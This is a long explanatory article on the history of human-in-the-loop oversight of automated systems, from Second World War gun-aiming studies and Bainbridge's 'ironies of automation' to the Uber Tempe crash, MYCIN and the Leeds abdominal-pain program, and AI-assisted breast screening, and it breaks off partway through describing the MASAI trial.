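# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI decisions: its history and its use in medical diagnosis

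## What human oversight of AI decisions means and where it came from

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person trains, checks, approves or can overrule an AI system before its output affects anyone. Doctors who read scans with the help of software work this way. In similar arrangements, pilots supervise an autopilot, soldiers authorize a weapon to fire, and content moderators decide what to do with posts that a filter has flagged. Both the idea and doubts about it predate modern AI, and some laws now require such oversight.

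In an interview with Michigan Law, Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, uses the example of a patient who photographs a mark on their arm, which an AI system diagnoses as precancerous. If the system simply returns its diagnosis, no human is in the loop. If the system only flags the mark and a dermatologist confirms the finding, a human is in the loop. In a middle arrangement, the human is *on* the loop, meaning that the system sends out diagnoses by itself while a dermatologist watches them on a screen and can stop one.

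With a human in the loop, an AI decision takes effect only after a person acts, while with a human on the loop, it takes effect unless a person intervenes. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody reviews the individual decision, although people may still audit the system from time to time. If a dermatologist in the loop is busy or looking elsewhere, the diagnosis waits for her, unless she clicks "confirm" without looking. If she is on the loop, the diagnosis goes through without her review. In both positions she is the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output and can change it.

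### From gun turrets to machine learning

The "loop" in "human in the loop" was originally a feedback loop, in which a controller compares where a thing is with where it should be, acts to shrink the gap, and compares again. A thermostat does this with temperature. During the Second World War, Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, studied gunners who aimed a power-driven gun by hand, and he treated the gunner as one component of such a loop. According to McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), he hoped the gunner's movements would follow from the aiming error by a roughly linear rule, since engineers already had good mathematics for linear machines. After the war, the US Navy and Air Force funded similar studies of pilots. The resulting models represent a pilot as an equation with a gain (how strongly the pilot corrects), a reaction delay of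 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and a few terms for anticipation and lag. A further term, the "remnant", covers whatever the pilot does that the equation misses.

In *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a NASA series whose tenth volume is titled "Man in the Loop", Smith (1967) described how the pilot's job had changed. Early aircraft needed constant correction from the pilot to stay stable. Autopilots took over that work, and the pilot became a "systems manager". Smith admitted that designers often gave the pilot a role in control because he was already on board for some other reason. He also wrote that a pilot who may interrupt an automatic system has to follow it actively the whole time, because adapting to the machine after taking over may take as long as 15 to 30 seconds, which can be fatal in an emergency.

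The phrase "human in the loop" is also used in simulation. *Simulating Systems Expertise* describes how psychologists and programmers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, simulated enemy attacks on an Air Force radar station between 1952 and 1954 to study how its personnel behaved. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, a real person operates a simulated machine. LIMSWiki's encyclopedia article *Human in the loop* contrasts this with a pure computer model, which, unlike a person, gives the same result every time for the same settings.

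By the late 1970s computers could do some work unaided, and designers had to choose how much to hand over. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) laid out the options for remotely operated underwater vehicles as a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5, where the person is in the loop, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, where the person is on the loop, the computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns about it.

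But a single scale doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Later work, some of it by Sheridan, separated four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, software that marks a suspicious spot on an image automates much of the analysis but doesn't decide whether to do a biopsy.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" spread through debates about weapons. Intentful's blog post *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* quotes a May 2009 planning document in which the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in drone operations. One attraction was that fifty combat patrols would need 150 pilots instead of 570 if one pilot supervised several aircraft. In 2012 Bonnie Docherty set out the three categories in a report for the campaign group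 Human Rights Watch.

Psychologists who study how people work with machines define "out of the loop" differently. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley count even supervising and monitoring an automated system as out-of-the-loop work. By their usage, the dermatologist watching the screen is out of the loop. They are concerned with whether she still understands what is happening, whereas the military categories are about whether she has the power to intervene. A person can easily have that power without understanding what is happening.

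Machine learning then broadened the phrase's meaning again, to cover training as well as operation. A model learns from examples, and people usually have to label those examples and correct the model's mistakes so that its next version does better. In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) use the term both for clinicians who validate, refine or override a recommendation and for clinicians whose feedback improves the model.

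### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case against relying on a human monitor. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

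Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for a long time may be a novice again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs to be better than average at a job he no longer practices. His knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retain such knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

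Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's deepest objection was that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A computer can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more precise criteria, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. And if the engineers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see by what standard the operator should overrule it.

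She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on simulators. Where someone must notice a rare event quickly, she recommended alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she thought the response should be automatic. None of this is cheap, and the last irony she describes is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator's help, may need the most spending on operator training.

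In a clinic, the arguments about attention and lost skill depend a good deal on how the work is set up. A dermatologist who confirms one lesion at a time does not have to watch a display that rarely changes, and she keeps in practice if she also sees patients without the software. The argument about checking depends much less on the setup, because anyone asked to approve the output of a system that is better than they are on average faces the problem Bainbridge described.

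### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, which made her a human on the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

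| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches back and forth between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
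| 1.5 | The label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The label changes to "bicycle", directly ahead; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second hold on braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | The hold continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Facing the road |
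| 0.02 | The automated system disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had deliberately included the hold on braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The car did not alert the operator when the hold began.

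Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with those features on, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. The Tempe crash is evidence that people do not stay watchful, and that Uber had planned as if they would.

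The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also listed Uber's poor supervision among the contributing causes. The operator had driven that route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months before. Uber checked the in-car video infrequently, but between April 2017 and February 2018 those checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. In the fall of 2017 the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB described the operator's behavior as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it so rarely fails. According to the NTSB's reading of the research, people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse at it as the automation improves.

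About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later, which supports Bainbridge's point about alarms. Before the crash itself, she had only a fifth of a second of warning.

### Why keep a person at all

AI systems also fail, often where a person would not. Any attentive driver would have recognized a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Software that learns from examples is least reliable on cases unlike them. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that classifies heart sounds as normal or abnormal. It was trained on recordings from people no older than 21, so a doctor has reason to be careful when using it on a seventy-year-old patient.

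A doctor may also have information that the model never receives. A photograph of a skin lesion does not include the patient's account of how fast it grew, or what treatment they would accept. Olawade and colleagues give this kind of context as a main reason for letting clinicians override a recommendation.

A system can also start to fail after months of working well, because of a software fault, a bad input, a cyberattack or *data drift*, in which the patients or equipment gradually stop resembling those in the training data. Someone who looks at the system's output every day might notice these failures, which tests done before installation will not reveal.

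The remaining reason is that someone has to answer for the decision. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis, and a court can hold the doctor responsible for it. Bainbridge thought humans would stay in automated systems partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without them. Unlike the other reasons, this one applies even if the person only signs the form and never catches an error. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share this accountability because they can track a system's results across many patients, while a physician sees one patient at a time, usually in a hurry.

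Price thinks that institutions are too quick to put a human in the loop. Clinicians often miss AI errors, he says, because they lack the time or training to look for them, or have learned to defer to a machine that is usually right. Often there is no specialist to do the checking, and a tool that needs an ophthalmologist to confirm its answers is not much use in a town without one. He advises institutions to decide what the human is there to do, since a person whom the hospital has equipped to explain results kindly to patients may be no good at checking that the results are correct.

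Olawade and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that clinicians and AI together outperform either alone. But their narrative review did not pool the results of the studies it covers, so it cannot show how large the advantage is or how often it fails to appear, which must be measured separately for each use.

### How to tell whether oversight works

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom it correctly flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. The heart-sound program had a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 89 percent. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have an abnormal heart sound, it would flag 97 of those 100 and miss 3. It would clear 801 of the other 900 and flag 99 by mistake.

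A doctor who listens only to the 196 recordings that the program flagged can reject the false alarms, which make up about half of them, but she won't find the 3 abnormal recordings it missed, which are among the 804 it cleared. To find those, she has to listen to all 804, nearly all of them normal, which is close to the kind of monitoring Bainbridge thought people could not keep up. In a population where only 1 person in 100 has an abnormal sound, she would have to listen to more than 8,800 cleared recordings to find the same 3.

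*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Suppose a doctor working alone judges 15 of 20 recordings correctly, a program working alone judges 16 correctly, and the doctor is right about 3 of the 4 the program gets wrong. If she keeps her own judgment on those 3 and accepts the program's answer on the rest, together they get 19 right. If she accepts every answer the program gives, they get 16, the same as the program alone.

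Schlicker and colleagues propose two alternative tests of whether oversight succeeds: the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the human alone. Both tests are worth running because their results can differ. The doctor who accepts everything the program says scores 16 out of 20, the same as the program, so she fails the first test. She passes the second because she would have scored 15 by herself. Suppose the program then deteriorates and gets only 10 right, and the doctor notices some of the errors, so that the pair scores 13. The pair now passes the first test but fails the second. A hospital that compared the pair only with the program would not find out that the doctor does better without it.

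## The first diagnostic programs: abdominal pain in Leeds and MYCIN

In the early 1970s, groups at the University of Leeds and Stanford University built programs that advised doctors about individual patients. Both groups intended doctors to make the decisions themselves. The Leeds program gave doctors a list of probabilities, while Stanford's program, MYCIN, also let them question its reasoning.

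### Bayes' theorem on a surgical ward

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at Leeds, chose acute abdominal pain because it is common, has a short list of likely causes, and often leads to an operation that reveals whether the diagnosis was right. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms on a form, and the computer printed a probability for each of seven causes. One of the seven was "non-specific" pain, which tends to settle by itself without doctors finding a cause.

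The program calculated its probabilities with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Take 100 patients who have either appendicitis or non-specific pain. In the proportions seen at Leeds, about 36 of them would have appendicitis and 64 non-specific pain. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the pain has moved to the lower right side in 75 percent of the patients with appendicitis and in 25 percent of the others. That makes 27 patients with appendicitis and 16 without, so a patient whose pain has moved there has a 63 percent chance of appendicitis:

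(0.36 × 0.75) / (0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.25) = 0.27 / 0.43 = 0.63

The calculation for the next symptom starts from that result. If two-thirds of patients with appendicitis have stiff abdominal muscles, and a quarter of the others do, 18 patients with appendicitis and 4 without it remain, and the probability of appendicitis rises to 82 percent. Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, recommend the theorem to doctors because it makes the assumptions behind a diagnosis explicit. The second step assumes that the two symptoms are unrelated among patients with the same disease. If they tend to occur together, the calculation counts some of the evidence twice and the probability comes out too high.

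During 1971 de Dombal's team ran the program on 304 patients at the General Infirmary at Leeds. They entered what the registrar, a surgeon still in training, had found on first seeing the patient. The program's top diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8 percent of patients. The registrars, who had the same findings, were right in 77 percent, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 percent, though the senior doctors often arrived hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

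The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. Following it blindly would have led to six unnecessary operations on patients with non-specific pain, while the surgeons performed more than twenty. The surgeons also kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours before deciding to operate.

Eight of the program's 25 failures involved patients with an urgent condition that was not on its list of possible diagnoses, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. The program could not have identified these conditions, so a surgeon checking the printout would have had to catch them. The trial could not show whether surgeons would do so, because the team withheld the program's answers to avoid influencing treatment. It only compared the program's diagnoses with those that doctors made without it.

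De Dombal's group thought of the program as a kind of stethoscope, which a doctor may disregard when it conflicts with everything else he knows about the patient. The comparison is a little generous to the program, which gave the doctor a conclusion rather than a sound to interpret.

The trial continued until August 1972 and eventually covered 552 patients. The surgeons' own diagnoses improved markedly while it ran, and the share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 percent. After the trial ended, the figures moved back toward their old levels. Working alongside the program seemed to help the surgeons, but it was not clear why.

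### From one hospital to eight

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of the program in eight British hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. By then the program ran on small desktop computers and used the records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The first doctor to see a patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6 percent of cases before the program arrived and in 65.3 percent afterwards. The share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent.

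These are before-and-after figures, so other changes in the hospitals could account for part of the improvement. But in four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues also divided the doctors into groups that received different parts of the package. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 percent with only the structured paper form, which made doctors collect the same information about every patient. It reached 64.8 percent with the form and the computer, so more than half of that gain came with the form alone. Doctors who also received reports on their own performance did better, averaging at least 68 percent in every hospital.

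This was a clear success by the second test of oversight, whether the human and machine together do at least as well as the human alone. The first test, whether they do better than the machine alone, is harder to apply. The program's top diagnosis was right in 68.2 percent of the cases run through it, slightly more often than the doctors' first diagnoses. The two rates cover different sets of patients, because doctors often skipped the computer when they thought the diagnosis was obvious, but there is no sign that the doctors' first judgment added anything to the program's. After tests and consultation with colleagues, the surgical teams were right in 74.2 percent of cases.

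The program did worse in Scotland. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports that it was right in 48 to 59 percent of 6,962 cases at three hospitals, and that an amended version reached 56 to 62 percent. Clinicians were right in 65 percent, so they would have been less accurate if they had always accepted the program's answer. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

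It is unclear why accuracy fell so far from the original 91.8 percent. Adams and colleagues noted that registrars had taken part in the first trial, while their own study relied on more junior doctors. Inexperience could reduce the program's accuracy as well as the doctors', because the program used only the findings people entered. If an inexperienced doctor misses tenderness in a patient's abdomen, the program calculates from a false finding, and the same doctor is poorly placed to see that the answer is wrong.

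### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford, advised on blood infections and later on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism. The program worked out which organisms were likely and recommended antibiotics to cover them.

MYCIN had about 450 if-then rules, which its developers wrote with specialists in infectious disease. One well-known rule runs roughly as follows: if the organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence supports or counts against the conclusion. It is an expert's judgment, whereas the Leeds probabilities came from counting patients. Unlike a probability,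 a certainty factor of 0.7 for streptococcus does not imply 0.3 against it.

When two rules support the same conclusion, the second closes part of the remaining gap to 1. If the first rule has a factor of 0.7 and the second has a factor of 0.4, the total is 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. Doubt about the facts lowers the result, so if the physician is only 0.8 certain of the stain, the first rule contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

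MYCIN worked backward from its goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could establish the identity, then for rules that could establish whether their conditions were met. It prompted the physician for any information it could not infer. The physician typed the answers and could qualify any he was unsure of, as described in the instructions in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*.

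He could also type WHY in reply to a question. If MYCIN had asked for the organism's shape, it would display the streptococcus rule. Typing WHY again brought up the next rule in the chain, which needed the organism's identity. Typing HOW showed the rules the program had used to reach a conclusion. The developers considered these explanations essential. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, they wrote that physicians have to take responsibility for the treatment and may be legally negligent if they don't understand the alternatives.

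But these explanations had limits as a way of finding mistakes. MYCIN could show a rule but not the medical theory behind it, so the physician had to know enough to recognize a bad rule. A rule that the developers had forgotten to write would not appear in any explanation. The program also depended on its user for some common sense. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once deliberately told it that a male patient's sample came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, and it accepted the answer.

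### The blinded test

In two early evaluations, specialists approved about 75 percent of MYCIN's advice. *The Problem of Evaluation*, from the same book, explains that the developers were dissatisfied because the specialists knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter, and because nobody knew what score a human expert would have received.

For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, those of eight people at Stanford, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

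| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the prescription missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5%, average 55.5% | 0 for three of them, 1 for each of the other two |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN led the best faculty member by only 2 ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. Even experts accepted only a little over half of what other experts prescribed, so a physician has no firm standard for overruling MYCIN.

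In three cases, MYCIN's advice failed to get approval from a majority of the evaluators. Each time it recommended penicillin, and many evaluators wanted a broader combination of drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. A physician reviewing the advice would have had to notice that penicillin might be too narrow. Yu and colleagues expected MYCIN to be most valuable to physicians with little experience of such infections, but those physicians would also have been the least able to check its advice.

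### Why physicians never used it

The developers had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its infectious-disease knowledge in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. Physicians had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions in each consultation, and few wanted to type anything. Some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. MYCIN also needed a type of expensive machine that hospitals did not have. It covered only a narrow range of infections, and a physician could telephone a specialist instead.

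MYCIN's developers also ran short of money and motivation. Medical funders wanted a finished product, and after three years only the agencies interested in computer science were still paying. Physicians at Stanford's own teaching hospital did not want the help, so the developers were designing for doctors elsewhere, whom they rarely met. They admitted they had been naive to think a good program for a real problem would be enough.

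MYCIN was not unusual in this. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reported that few if any programs were then working as consultants to physicians.

### The "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, was more ambitious because it was meant to diagnose almost anything an internist might see. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 published hospital cases in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a single case took the user 60 to 90 minutes. The user had to translate the patient's story into a vocabulary that grew to 5,000 findings, and much of the story was lost. For instance, the program could not properly represent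 the order in which symptoms had appeared, though a doctor may recognize appendicitis by that order.

Miller and Masarie, who had helped develop a diagnostic program themselves, came to reject the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the physician brings a case to the program, answers its questions and waits for its conclusion. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) blamed the poor acceptance of such programs partly on the overambitious role that designers had given them. Shortliffe agreed in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), although MYCIN had worked in much the same way. He accepted that the model wasted physicians' skill as observers and gave them too little control over how to use the program's knowledge.

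The Pittsburgh group's alternative was Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools built on INTERNIST-1's knowledge of diseases. Physicians could enter a few puzzling findings and get a ranked list of possible causes within seconds or minutes. They could also propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings it explained, the expected findings that were absent, and what to check next. Shortliffe's group experimented with a similar approach in ONCOCIN, a cancer treatment program that interrupted only if the physician's plan was significantly worse than its own. Proposing a diagnosis or plan first gave physicians something to compare with the program's output.

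QMR reached the market but is no longer sold. Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers got too little training. At demonstrations, even very able clinicians could not use it productively after an hour's lecture. In *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller (2002) says that the diagnostic programs that spread were small ones for jobs such as reading electrocardiograms. In the same talk, he called the user the program's "pilot" and argued that researchers should evaluate the person and program together.

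Their developers had by then settled on having the program advise the physician, who would make the decision. A US policy of the 1980s favored software that left room for human intervention, and doctors now consult language models in a similar way. No one had tested whether physicians catch the program's errors. Adams and colleagues came closest to doing so. They worried that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer, but thought that this had not happened. They did not report how often doctors followed the program when it was wrong or overruled it when it was right.

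## Breast screening: computer marks on mammograms, then AI triage

Breast screening gave researchers a better chance to see how doctors respond to a machine's mistakes, because large numbers of women go through the same procedure and a biopsy or cancer registry eventually shows which of them had cancer. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts, normally with two views of each. A radiologist looks for lumps and specks of calcium, then either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. Screening finds cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 women, so most of the job is looking at healthy breasts, the kind of monotonous watching that worried Bainbridge.

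### Marks on a mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved for mammograms in 1998, marks patterns that might be cancer. The radiologist is supposed to read the images first, then look at the marks and decide whether any justifies a recall. She is in the loop to reject the software's false alarms, but the software is also meant to catch what she overlooks.

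American clinics adopted CAD quickly, probably in large part for financial reasons. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

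The early results from ordinary clinics were poor. Researchers linked cancer registries to 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. At the seven facilities that introduced CAD during those years, sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but that could easily be chance, since only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with CAD. Specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Radiologists ordered about 20 percent more biopsies, but the number of cancers they found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

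Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, also rose from 28 to 37 percent of the cancers found. It often appears as specks of calcium, which CAD software tends to mark. Some of these cancers would never have harmed the woman.

In those years mammograms were on X-ray film, and radiologists were new to the marks. Lehman and colleagues looked again using digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, comparing 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it by a total of 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was 91.6 percent with CAD and 91.4 percent without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result.

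The most worrying figure came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but not differences between the clinics where they worked, and the mammograms weren't randomly assigned. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup.

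They also explain CAD's failure with arithmetic. By the most optimistic estimate, CAD raises detection by a fifth, which means about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist has to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks and still act on the one that marks the cancer, even though she had not thought that spot worth pursuing.

A radiologist who takes the computer's marks seriously recalls many healthy women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. The cases included 31 earlier mammograms that had been judged normal, from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42 percent of readings instead of 32, but they also recalled healthy women in 24 percent of readings instead of 17. If a radiologist gets used to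 dismissing marks, she will probably dismiss the useful one as well. A mark can also only help with a spot she has overlooked. Radiologists miss many cancers because they see the spot and judge it harmless, and a mark may not change their minds.

The second test of oversight is whether the human and the software together do at least as well as the human alone. At best, radiologists did as well with CAD as without it. A combined measure of sensitivity and specificity was significantly lower with CAD in both sets of American data. Radiologists with CAD easily passed the first test, which compares them with the software alone, but that means little. In the 19-radiologist experiment, the software marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer, so a clinic that recalled every woman with a mark would have recalled nearly everyone.

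### Cancers without a mark

An average can hide what happens on the cancers that software misses. In a British trial, CAD had made no measurable difference to the sensitivity or specificity of 50 readers, who included trained radiographers as well as doctors. But the trial contained few cancers that the software had failed to mark. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together a set with many more for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The set contained the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put its marks in the wrong place for 11 and left 9 unmarked.

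Twenty readers read the set with the marks. They recommended recall for 52 percent of the cancers, compared with an average of 76 percent with CAD in the earlier trial. To test whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers then gave the same mammograms, without marks, to 19 other readers.

| What the software had done | Correct decisions by readers with CAD | Correct decisions by readers without CAD |
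|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no mark | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no mark | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases only partly explains the readers' errors. When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers with CAD were right less than half as often as readers without it. Experienced readers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers with CAD were still right 33 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for readers without it.

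Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching early when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed the abnormality but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. CAD's designers never intended readers to use it for that decision.

Treating an unmarked mammogram as reassuring makes some sense, though. Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software marks 90 percent of the cancers and three-quarters of the healthy women's mammograms, which is roughly how this product performed. Before the reader sees the marks, the chance of cancer is 1 in 200. A mark raises it only to about 1 in 167, whereas the absence of marks lowers it to about 1 in 500. A reader could learn this pattern from experience and relax a little whenever a mammogram had no marks. She would usually be right to, but any cancers she missed as a result would be ones the software had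 also missed, so only she could have found them.

The readers barely noticed how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, though it had missed about twice as large a share this time. Five found its marks more useful than before.

The percentages may not accurately measure the software's effect, because the two groups were different people and the researchers could not assign them at random. Readers with CAD also did somewhat worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the software is unlikely to have misled them, so they may have been a slightly weaker group. The set was also artificial. Half the women had cancer, and the software failed on two-thirds of those cancers. Such failures are much rarer in a real clinic, so the total harm would be smaller.

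Later experiments had similar results. According to *The message matters*, people in several of them missed more cancers when an aid failed to highlight the right place than when they had no aid. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists misjudged many more mammograms when a supposed AI gave them deliberately wrong ratings. In Kunar and Watson's (2023) *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD had no effect, but a stronger warning with stronger instructions made them rely on it less.

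### Sorting mammograms by risk

Newer software can score a whole examination, so a screening program can focus its radiologists' time on the examinations more likely to show cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three uses for the software: replacing one of two radiologists, sorting examinations by risk, and advising a radiologist while she reads.

Many European programs use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, though many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a pooled analysis that estimated that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 mammograms read by a second radiologist.

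The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening with AI. Only 0.2 percent of women declined to take part, so the participants closely resembled the ordinary screening population.

In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second knew the first's conclusion. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

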